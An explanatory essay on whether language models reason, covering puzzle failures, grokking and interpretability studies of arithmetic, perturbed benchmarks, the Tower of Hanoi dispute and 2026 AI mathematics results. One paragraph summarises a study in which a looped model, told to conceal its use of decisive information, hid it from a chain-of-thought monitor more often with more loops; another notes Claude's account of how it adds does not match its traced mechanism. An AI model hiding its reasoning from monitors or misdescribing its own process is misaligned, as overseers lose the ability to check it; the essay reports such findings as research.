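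According to TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs*, the company Sapient Intelligence found that o3-mini-high, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 all scored 0% on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard puzzles. The article, an opinion piece by the head of a company developing a rival to the transformer, attributes the scores to the models' architecture. It argues that language models can't keep several possibilities open at once or undo a guess without putting every thought into words.

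The poor results of three early-2025 models on hard Sudokus don't show that transformers are inherently bad at them. A chain of thought can record a guess, work through its consequences and return to an earlier grid, although this may take a great many tokens. The article concedes that a model with access to code can write a program that solves the puzzle, but doesn't count this as reasoning. The program still gives a correct grid to anyone who needs one. The objection that writing a program isn't reasoning is stronger for tasks whose rules are too vague to program, such as weighing conflicting legal precedents, but Sudoku scores are poor evidence of how well models do those tasks.

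People who want to supervise a model can't read its hidden steps. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether adding such steps makes the written reasoning less revealing in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a small looped model. Each problem contained information that was decisive for the answer, and the prompt told the model to conceal that it had used this information. A monitor then checked whether the written reasoning still revealed the use. Increasing the number of loops from four to eight reduced the share of cases where it was revealed from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science problems. The effect was weaker or followed a different pattern on some other tasks, and looped models were not much harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

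Ordinary models are also getting better at reasoning without writing. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. That is compatible with the TC0 theorem, which limits what a fixed number of layers can do but not how well a model uses them. An 80-layer model that follows cups one swap per layer can follow at most 80 swaps, but one that has learned to combine swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, could in principle follow thousands.

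## What procedures training builds inside a network

The number of layers limits what a network can compute in one pass, but many procedures fit within that limit. A network that answers "95" to "36 + 59 =" may have stored that sum, combined a few rules of thumb, or used a method that works for any two numbers. Critics who call language models "statistical" usually mean that the models have no such general method.

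### What "statistical" leaves open

Training is statistical because it adjusts the weights to lower an average penalty over many examples. But knowing how the weights were found is not enough to know what they compute. Fitting a curve to measurements of a falling stone is also statistical, and it can produce the law that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time.

As a claim about the mechanism, "statistical" could refer to either of the first two items below, and it usually serves to deny the third:

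- A lookup table stores an answer for each case and has nothing to offer for other cases.
- Heuristics are partial rules, such as "the answer ends in 5". Each covers many cases but rarely settles the answer alone.
- An algorithm is a procedure that gives the right answer in every case of some kind.

Mixtures are common. Children learn written addition as an algorithm, but it relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums.

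The next-token penalty can reward all three. Suppose a network is learning sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and spreads its probability evenly over the answers it can't rule out. For 36 + 59, the penalty is the natural logarithm of how many remain:

| What the network has learned about the answer | Possible answers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| It lies between 0 and 198 | 199 | 5.3 |
| It ends in 5 | 20 | 3.0 |
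| It lies between 88 and 97 | 10 | 2.3 |
| It ends in 5 and lies between 88 and 97 | 1 | 0 |
| The stored sum, or the full method of addition | 1 | 0 |

Training proceeds in small steps, so it tends to pick up shortcuts that lower the penalty immediately. Here, each of the two shortcuts does so, and together they do as well as the full method. Lookup won't work for every task, because some have too many cases. There are 10²⁰ addition problems with two numbers of up to ten digits, far more than any network can store. A general method has the advantage when there are too many cases to store and the available shortcuts still leave errors.

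### A network that memorises first and generalises later

The clearest example of a network learning an algorithm comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon answered all the training sums correctly, but its accuracy on the others stayed low. After about 10,000 rounds through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

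Nanda and colleagues then worked out the network's method. It converts each number a into an angle, which is k × a/113 of a full turn for some whole number k. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and passing a full turn automatically subtracts 113. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

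sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

Finally, the network scores every possible answer by taking the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The right answer has a difference of zero, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

Take 70 + 80. The total is 150, so the answer is 150 − 113 = 37. With k = 14 and leaving out full turns, 70 becomes 76/113 of a turn and 80 becomes 103/113. Together they make 179/113, or 66/113 after a full turn, which is exactly the angle for 37. But the angle for 45 is 65/113, so 45 scores almost as well. The network avoids such confusions by using five values of k and adding up the scores. With equal weights, they are:

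| k | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies, the values of k, made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except these five lowered its penalty by 70%. So the network depends on the rotations, and the rest of its output is mostly noise.

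The learning behind the sudden jump in accuracy was gradual. Until about round 1,400, removing the five frequencies did little harm, because the network was relying on memorised answers. Between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, removing them did more and more harm, even on training sums, although the network's scores with the frequencies left in hardly changed. The memorised answers then faded, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped only at that stage.

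The networks switched because of weight decay, a common training setting that continually shrinks all the weights. The rotation method works with smaller weights than storing thousands of answers does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never grokked. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

Rotation also appears in networks other than transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric formulas in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. Training can also produce other solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task.

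### A race that depends on size

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes memorised answers and the general method as competing inside one network. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) timed the two separately, mainly on modular division. They timed memorisation by training small transformers on random answers, which follow no rule, and counting the rounds until a network reproduced 99% of them. For generalisation, they trained on real divisions and counted the rounds until a network got 99% of unseen cases right.

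Networks well above the size needed to memorise their training answers still learned the rule without memorising first. Song and Ye estimate that their networks store 0.785 bits per parameter. With a prime of 113, memorising the training answers takes about 43,000 bits, so 55,000 parameters should be enough.

Speed turned out to matter more than room. With P for the number of parameters, p for the prime and f for the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill, the fitted formulas are

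rounds to memorise = 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

rounds to generalise = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

For a prime of 113, they give roughly these times:

| Parameters | Rounds to memorise | Rounds to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 6,800 | 240 |
| 220,000 | 140 | 110 |
| 440,000 | 20 | 50 |

Both processes speed up as the network grows, but memorisation speeds up much more. The smallest of these networks should therefore learn the rule directly, while the largest should memorise first and grok later. Ranking ten primes by the network size at which the two measured times crossed gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988). Grokking typically began at a size about a third smaller than predicted.

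A larger prime means more answers to memorise. The formulas predict that no network of any size will consistently memorise first when the prime is above about 168. That prediction was roughly right. Song and Ye found five exceptions at primes of 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

A larger network may still memorise a small dataset before it finds the rule, because extra size also makes memorising easier. More data makes memorising harder. Morris and colleagues calculate that language models train on far more text than they can store, which should favour rules overall. The formulas don't carry over to language models, since they need refitting for each task and training setup, and the results for networks of different depths were inconclusive.

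### How language models add

Language models learn to add along with everything else in their training text. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. The only number that fits both is 95. The last-digit path looks up the sum of two single digits rather than the answer to the whole problem.

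The model uses the same step outside arithmetic exercises. In one citation of the journal *Polymer*, it had to predict the year volume 36 appeared. The journal's numbering starts from 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The component for "6 + 9" was active again, and when the researchers replaced it with the one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998. A stored copy of "36 + 59 = 95" couldn't be reused like this.

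When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but the tracing showed no such step. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add through one process and to describe addition through another, which imitates human explanations. Later work from Anthropic suggests that this gap is common. According to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company said in July 2026 that Claude can report on and reason with only a small set of its internal representations, while much more of its processing is automatic.

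*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a less orderly mechanism in four open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The study examined individual neurons, the units of the feed-forward layers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range slightly more probable. Other neurons respond to different patterns in the numbers. Their contributions add up to favour 158, although no single neuron singles it out.

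Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of the middle and later layers were enough for most of an 8-billion-parameter model's arithmetic. They classified 91% of these neurons as heuristics and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised sums or an algorithm. Their standard was fairly loose, since they counted a neuron if its responses overlapped with a heuristic's expected pattern by more than 60%. The heuristics developed gradually from early in training, and there was no sign that another method later replaced them.

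In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. They found that each model represents a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers' helices to the last token. The next few feed-forward layers combine them into the helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into the answer. This closely resembles the rotation method in the small network.

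Kantamneni and Tegmark, however, could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so they inferred the trigonometric formulas from its inputs and outputs. Their evidence was also weaker for Llama than for the other models.

The two accounts are probably more compatible than their conclusions suggest. A neuron that follows the circle of 10 responds to the last digit, and one that follows the circle of 100 responds to a broad range of results. Each looks like a heuristic on its own, but together they can carry out a rotation. Claude's two paths also separate size from last digit. Even so, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

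None of these mechanisms is the schoolbook algorithm, which works for numbers of any length. The studies of open-weight models used numbers short enough to fit in one token, and the Claude study traced two-digit sums. A rule for results between 150 and 180 does not help with twenty-digit numbers, and a model that uses a helix whose largest circle repeats after 100 needs an additional method to handle them.

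Claude 3.5 Haiku also has structured procedures for tasks other than arithmetic. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how it decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths. It represents the running character count as a position on a curve, which attention heads then transform.

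The model can also plan words well before writing them. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Before it began the second line, it had active representations of "rabbit" and "habit". Suppressing these and activating "green" at that point changed how the line ended. The researchers found such planning in about half of the poems they examined, so a model that produces one token at a time can still work towards a later word.

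### Game boards and planetary orbits

Some rules go further and describe the world that produced the data. The board game Othello is a popular test because researchers can train a network only on lists of moves, then check whether it keeps track of the pieces. Earlier studies used probes, simple programs that predict the state of the board from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that this activity contains the information, but doesn't by itself show that the network uses it.

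In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested instead whether networks could apply their knowledge to new tasks. They trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games, after which each network's top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time. They then gave every board position a random label and trained the networks on a few examples. A network that works from the board position should give the same label to two games that reach the same position. The transformer did so in 70% of cases, no more often than a transformer that had never learned Othello. The other four designs benefited from learning the game, but reached only 56–68%.

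In further tests, the researchers trained one network to draw the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were the same as those on the real one. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. This makes sense because training penalised the networks for wrong moves but never tested them on the board itself. An Othello network can therefore encode much of the board without having a complete and reusable model of it.

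Vafa and colleagues found a more striking gap in a transformer with 109 million parameters that they trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further on examples of gravitational force and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance. For one sample of solar systems, the network's formula was

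force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

where m₁ is one of the masses. The distance doesn't appear at all, and each of five samples produced a different formula. The network had learned to predict orbits without learning what causes them.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned only an imprecise map of space, which made distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute accurately.

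Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could use, and probed its activity for forces and for the shape of the orbit. A value of 1 is a perfect reading:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
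| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's laws explain the difference. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

To predict an orbit from only two positions, a network needs the acceleration, which gravity determines. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. So the network with the longer context did find a rule, and it gave better predictions because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Newton's law is more useful for questions outside the training task, such as how strong the force is.

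The study doesn't show that a network would discover an unknown law. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need two. All their planets orbited the same sun, so the network never had to work out the sun's mass. The researchers used probes and didn't repeat the test of whether the network could apply what it had learned to a new task.

### How far the small networks are a guide

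These studies support different answers to the question of mechanism, partly because they ask for different things:

| Study | Task | Mechanism it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Addition modulo 113 | Lookup at first, then an algorithm |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Two-digit addition in Claude | Small lookups within a structured procedure |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Short sums in open-weight models | Heuristics |
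| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Two-digit addition in open-weight models | An algorithm, with one step inferred |
| Vafa and colleagues | Othello and planetary orbits | Heuristics tied to the training task |
| Liu and colleagues | Simplified planetary orbits | An algorithm that depends on the available context |

Lookup alone does not explain any of the trained networks' final abilities. The word "statistical" is wrong as a general description of how these models work if it means retrieving stored continuations. It is accurate for some tasks if it means applying a patchwork of partial rules, though such rules can also handle many cases that never appeared in training.

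The small networks are most useful as proof that ordinary training can produce an algorithm, and the signs of rotation in GPT-J suggest that this also happens in language models. The long delay before grokking is a poorer guide to language models, because Nanda's network went through the same 3,800 or so sums thousands of times, while a language model sees most passages only a few times. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern (2024) proposes training oversized language models on small, varied datasets to make them grok, but rates the idea "unlikely" to be right. Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models use many more mechanisms at once, and that finding even one took a great deal of manual work.

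The arithmetic studies are also limited to models from 2024 or earlier that answered without written reasoning. A model that writes out a long addition digit by digit can follow the schoolbook algorithm, using its internal heuristics only for the one-digit sums. Finding heuristics inside a single pass through the network therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm in the written steps.

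## How models do on altered problems and on problems nobody had solved

Companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so few people can look for algorithms inside them. But anyone can change a detail in a problem that a model solves and see whether the model still answers correctly.

Suppose a model can work out how many apples Sophie has left after giving away 5 of her 12. If Sophie becomes Omar, 12 becomes 31, or the apples are described as green, the solution is still one subtraction. These changes should lower the accuracy of a model that relies on familiar wording, but not of one that has learned to subtract.

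A model that reasons may still lose points on altered problems, because larger numbers make arithmetic harder and an added detail can make a question ambiguous. A model may also keep its score without reasoning if its training text included many variations of the same problem.

### What older models got wrong

GSM8K is a popular collection of school mathematics problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. This suggests contamination, meaning that some test questions were in the training data. But GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, scored almost as high on the new versions as on the originals.

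Chance alone can explain how much scores varied between sets of questions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues also saw as a sign of fragile reasoning. Google's small Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. But if a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart.

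Adding an irrelevant remark to a problem gave better evidence that models rely on surface patterns than changing its numbers did. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. One small model's score fell by more than 65% on such problems, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also did significantly worse. School problems rarely contain a number that the solution doesn't need, so using every number nearly always works in training, and the models made the mistake that this habit would produce.

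All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Competitions set new problems each year, so they are a better guide to newer models. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* reports that OpenAI and Google each scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that GPT-5.6 solved all six problems in 2026 in a single attempt. Newer models may still sometimes be misled by irrelevant details, but Mirzadeh and colleagues' suspicion that models only replicate reasoning steps from their training data doesn't fit the models of 2026.

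The "reversal curse" is a model's failure to recall a learned fact in reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model later given only the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. GPT-4 showed the same weakness with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

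The next-token penalty explains much of this. Training on the sentence makes the film's title more probable after Daphne's name, but doesn't make her name more probable after the title. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model whose training includes filling gaps in a text, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by also training on text in reverse order, with names kept intact. They argue that more ordinary text wouldn't solve it, because rare facts remain rare however much text there is. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 still did worse on reversed questions in Calderon and colleagues' test, though reasoning helped them recover many facts. The curse affects only facts stored in the weights, so a model that has the sentence about Daphne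 in its context window can easily say who directed the film.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested whether models do better when the right answer is likely text. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. The procedure is the same for any message, but GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were probable sentences and only 13% of those that were improbable. In a 2024 follow-up, the same group found that OpenAI's o1 was much better than earlier models at unusual versions of familiar tasks, but still did better when the answer was likely text.

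### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, started the best-known argument about whether models reason. Its main puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move n disks, the player first moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then moves the largest, then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

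moves for n disks = 2 × (moves for n − 1 disks) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 127 moves with seven disks and 1,023 with ten. Researchers asked models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini to list every move, and checked the lists with a program. The models did well with few disks, but their accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks and almost none with nine.

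Other findings seemed to point to a failure of reasoning. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt barely helped. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

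The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Claude Opus mostly wrote, argued that the tests were at fault, first because the answers were too long. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not for 13, and models sometimes stopped early and wrote that they wanted to avoid a long answer. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, which is too early for a length limit to explain. In a typical failure shown in *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, made 22 correct moves on seven disks, then an illegal one, and at move 63 wrote that all the disks had reached the target peg.

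The second objection concerned a real error in another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The boat held three people, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs, so models had been marked as failing on puzzles that have no solution. Apple's researchers removed those cases. They pointed out that the models mostly failed even with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 crossings.

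Instead of asking for a list of 32,767 moves, Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. In a small number of trials, nearly all the programs were right. That shows the models had the procedure available, though they may have remembered it, because writing this program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues consider such answers irrelevant because they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself.

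In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They requested only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still struggled from about eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, it reliably brought 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It found four or five pairs with a boat for three much harder, so a puzzle's size is a poor guide to its difficulty.

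### Why many small errors look like a collapse

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a better explanation of the Hanoi results. They assume that attention is slightly inaccurate at every step and that these inaccuracies add up over a long task. The model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. In a simple case, where the error can grow in two independent directions, their formula for the chance of a perfect answer becomes

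accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

Here c is the number of moves and r is a small noise rate. With r set to 0.0001 as an illustration, it gives:

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% |

The noise rate is the same in every row, but accuracy still falls sharply between six and eight disks because each added disk doubles the number of moves.

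To test this, Raju and Netrapalli gave DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models a simple rule for choosing each move, and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised list would not help. The models only had to follow the rule, yet their accuracy still fell with length as the formula predicts. The formula also fitted nearly all of the other seven tasks, including multiplication and reversing lists. It did not fit addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because the model switches methods depending on the length of the numbers, but it did fit when the prompt prescribed one method.

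If execution errors cause the collapse, shorter steps and checks should prevent it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a 20-disk puzzle into single moves. Each call to a model received only what it needed for the next move, and the system chose that move by a vote among several answers. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, using a fairly small model without written reasoning. The researchers had decided how to divide the task, so this is evidence about reliability, not planning.

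Accumulated noise poorly explains the failures on River Crossing, where models often went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so the models' training included few examples. These early failures support the pattern-matching view better than the Hanoi curve does.

### Newer evidence of brittleness

In a February 2026 survey, Song and colleagues collected many failures of this kind and put the studies in a public database. Live Science lists some of these failures, such as models repeating an answer after a user says it is wrong, or answering differently when a question is reworded. Song and colleagues also criticise the tests, because questions leak into training data and most scores count only the final answer.

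Shojaee and colleagues found a hint of such leaks in results from the AIME mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 problems than on those from 2024, which suggests that the newer problems were slightly easier. But the models did worse on the newer problems, possibly because the 2024 problems had been online for longer.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent puzzle test, covering nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi, and models as recent as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain difficulty. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and doing better on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

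These results show that models from around the end of 2025 still failed on long or tightly constrained puzzles, but not why they failed. Steady small errors are enough to produce an abrupt drop in performance, though Utsho and colleagues assume that such a drop points to pattern matching and that real reasoning would get worse gradually. The study's sample solution for measuring four litres with jugs of three and five litres is also wrong, because it stops one pour too soon.

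Brittleness of this kind can also disappear quickly. A model that can't correct its mistakes has an even chance of finishing 69 steps if it gets 99% of steps right, and 693 steps if it gets 99.9% right. This is the same arithmetic as in LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses it to explain why small gains on short tests can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. A puzzle that no model could solve in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

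### Problems with no published solution

An unsolved problem is a stricter test than an altered one, because no training text contains its solution. According to *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt judged in January 2026 that models could handle problems at about contest level. In May an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the proof within a week to refute another major conjecture.

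More solutions to open problems followed over the summer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

On 6 October OpenAI published solutions to 372 problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000, and that each solution took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by its public models. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model mostly worked from a single prompt, so the release shows what a model can do with almost no human guidance.

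Not every result held up. In *Slopocalypse*, a blog post on the release, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that some proofs were wrong, and Mowshowitz counts three withdrawn manuscripts, none with a computer-checked proof. Only 127 of the 372 solutions came with formal code. Woit also asks whether the model had access to mathematicians' private work. Hindustan Times reports in *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* that an academic had raised the same suspicion about the Navier-Stokes proof and that OpenAI denied it. Leaked drafts could explain an individual result, but they are unlikely to explain hundreds across so many fields.

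The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859, was proved on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of the proof-checking language Lean. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs. Another mathematician had an unfinished 900-page draft, but it takes a different approach.

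In an account that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right way of transferring them. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, making dozens of suggestions that amazed him. The proof is therefore evidence of what a model can do with expert guidance, and the October release is better evidence of what a model can do alone.

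Sceptics reasonably attributed the early successes to search. In August, The Indian Express argued that AI is good at sifting through vast numbers of possibilities, but that it was still unclear whether AI could produce new concepts. The unit-distance result and a July result on the Jacobian conjecture were both counterexamples, which a search can sometimes find without any new theory.

The results since then don't fit that pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI had settled 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than mathematicians had settled from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI doesn't owe its success mainly to counterexamples.

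### Which pattern-matching claims survive

Models can do more than retrieve or lightly edit existing text. There was no finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis to retrieve, and the checkers would have rejected a reworded version of an older argument.

A weaker claim is that models only recombine known techniques. That may describe the Riemann proof, since Alpöge traces its argument to an older method by Stepanov, but it also describes much of human mathematics. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, and a new connection is a recombination. Some results may go beyond recombination. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains a completely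 new construction. Mathematicians will need months to work out how much of the Riemann proof is new. Even if the claim about recombination is true, it no longer predicts which problems a model will fail to solve.

Models may still be unreliable. They may do better when the correct answer is a likely one, follow habits that a question's wording triggers, and lose track during long tasks. The mathematical results hardly test for these weaknesses, because people mostly see the attempts that succeeded. OpenAI's 372 solutions amount to about 9% of the problems it posed, and the company hasn't said which ones its model failed to solve. A model can also make many mistakes and still produce a perfect proof if a checker rejects its faulty attempts.

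### Why other work lags behind mathematics

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as animations, architectural plans and video games. People compare each result with a professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. Agents have reached an acceptance rate of 41.3%. This isn't directly comparable with the 9% of open problems that OpenAI's model solved, because professionals had already completed every project in the index, while nobody had solved the mathematical problems. Mathematicians can also run a checker to discard failed attempts, but a client has to inspect every animation to find the good ones.

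One explanation for the gap is that mathematics is unusually easy to check, both during training and afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". The reliance on checking would also explain why success in mathematics brings less understanding than mathematicians want. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether it is illuminating, and more than two dozen Fields medallists complained in September that AI companies were pursuing solutions at the expense of insight.

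Another explanation is that companies have concentrated on mathematics and code. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing power for the Millennium Prize Problems after hearing that Anthropic had solved one, while companies are not competing in this way on tasks such as wedding planning. If training focus is the main cause, scores elsewhere should rise as developers turn to those areas. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen quickly from 2.5% when the test appeared in October 2025. Better training on office and design work could explain the rise, but so could general improvement.

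The third possibility is that models lack an ability that mathematics doesn't require. Peiyang Song, a co-author of the February survey, told Live Science that human-level reasoning may need new architectures, better models of the world and physical interaction with it. Understanding AI also suggests that the skill behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. Claude's own forecast is an odd example of uneven ability, since it gave a probability of only 0.05% that someone would prove the hypothesis within about 40 days. Human forecasters also did badly. Just before the announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035.

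Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, because a program can also check a Sudoku or a River Crossing plan, and models have failed at both. But these failures don't show that models lack an ability, either. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are just as easy to score, and the best score on them rose from almost zero to perfect within months. The case for a missing ability would be stronger if models kept failing at a kind of work for years after developers had found a dependable way to grade it and trained models on it. Nobody has a dependable way to grade most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index yet, since a client may reject an animation for reasons that aren't in the instructions.

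## What more computing power buys, and where it could stop

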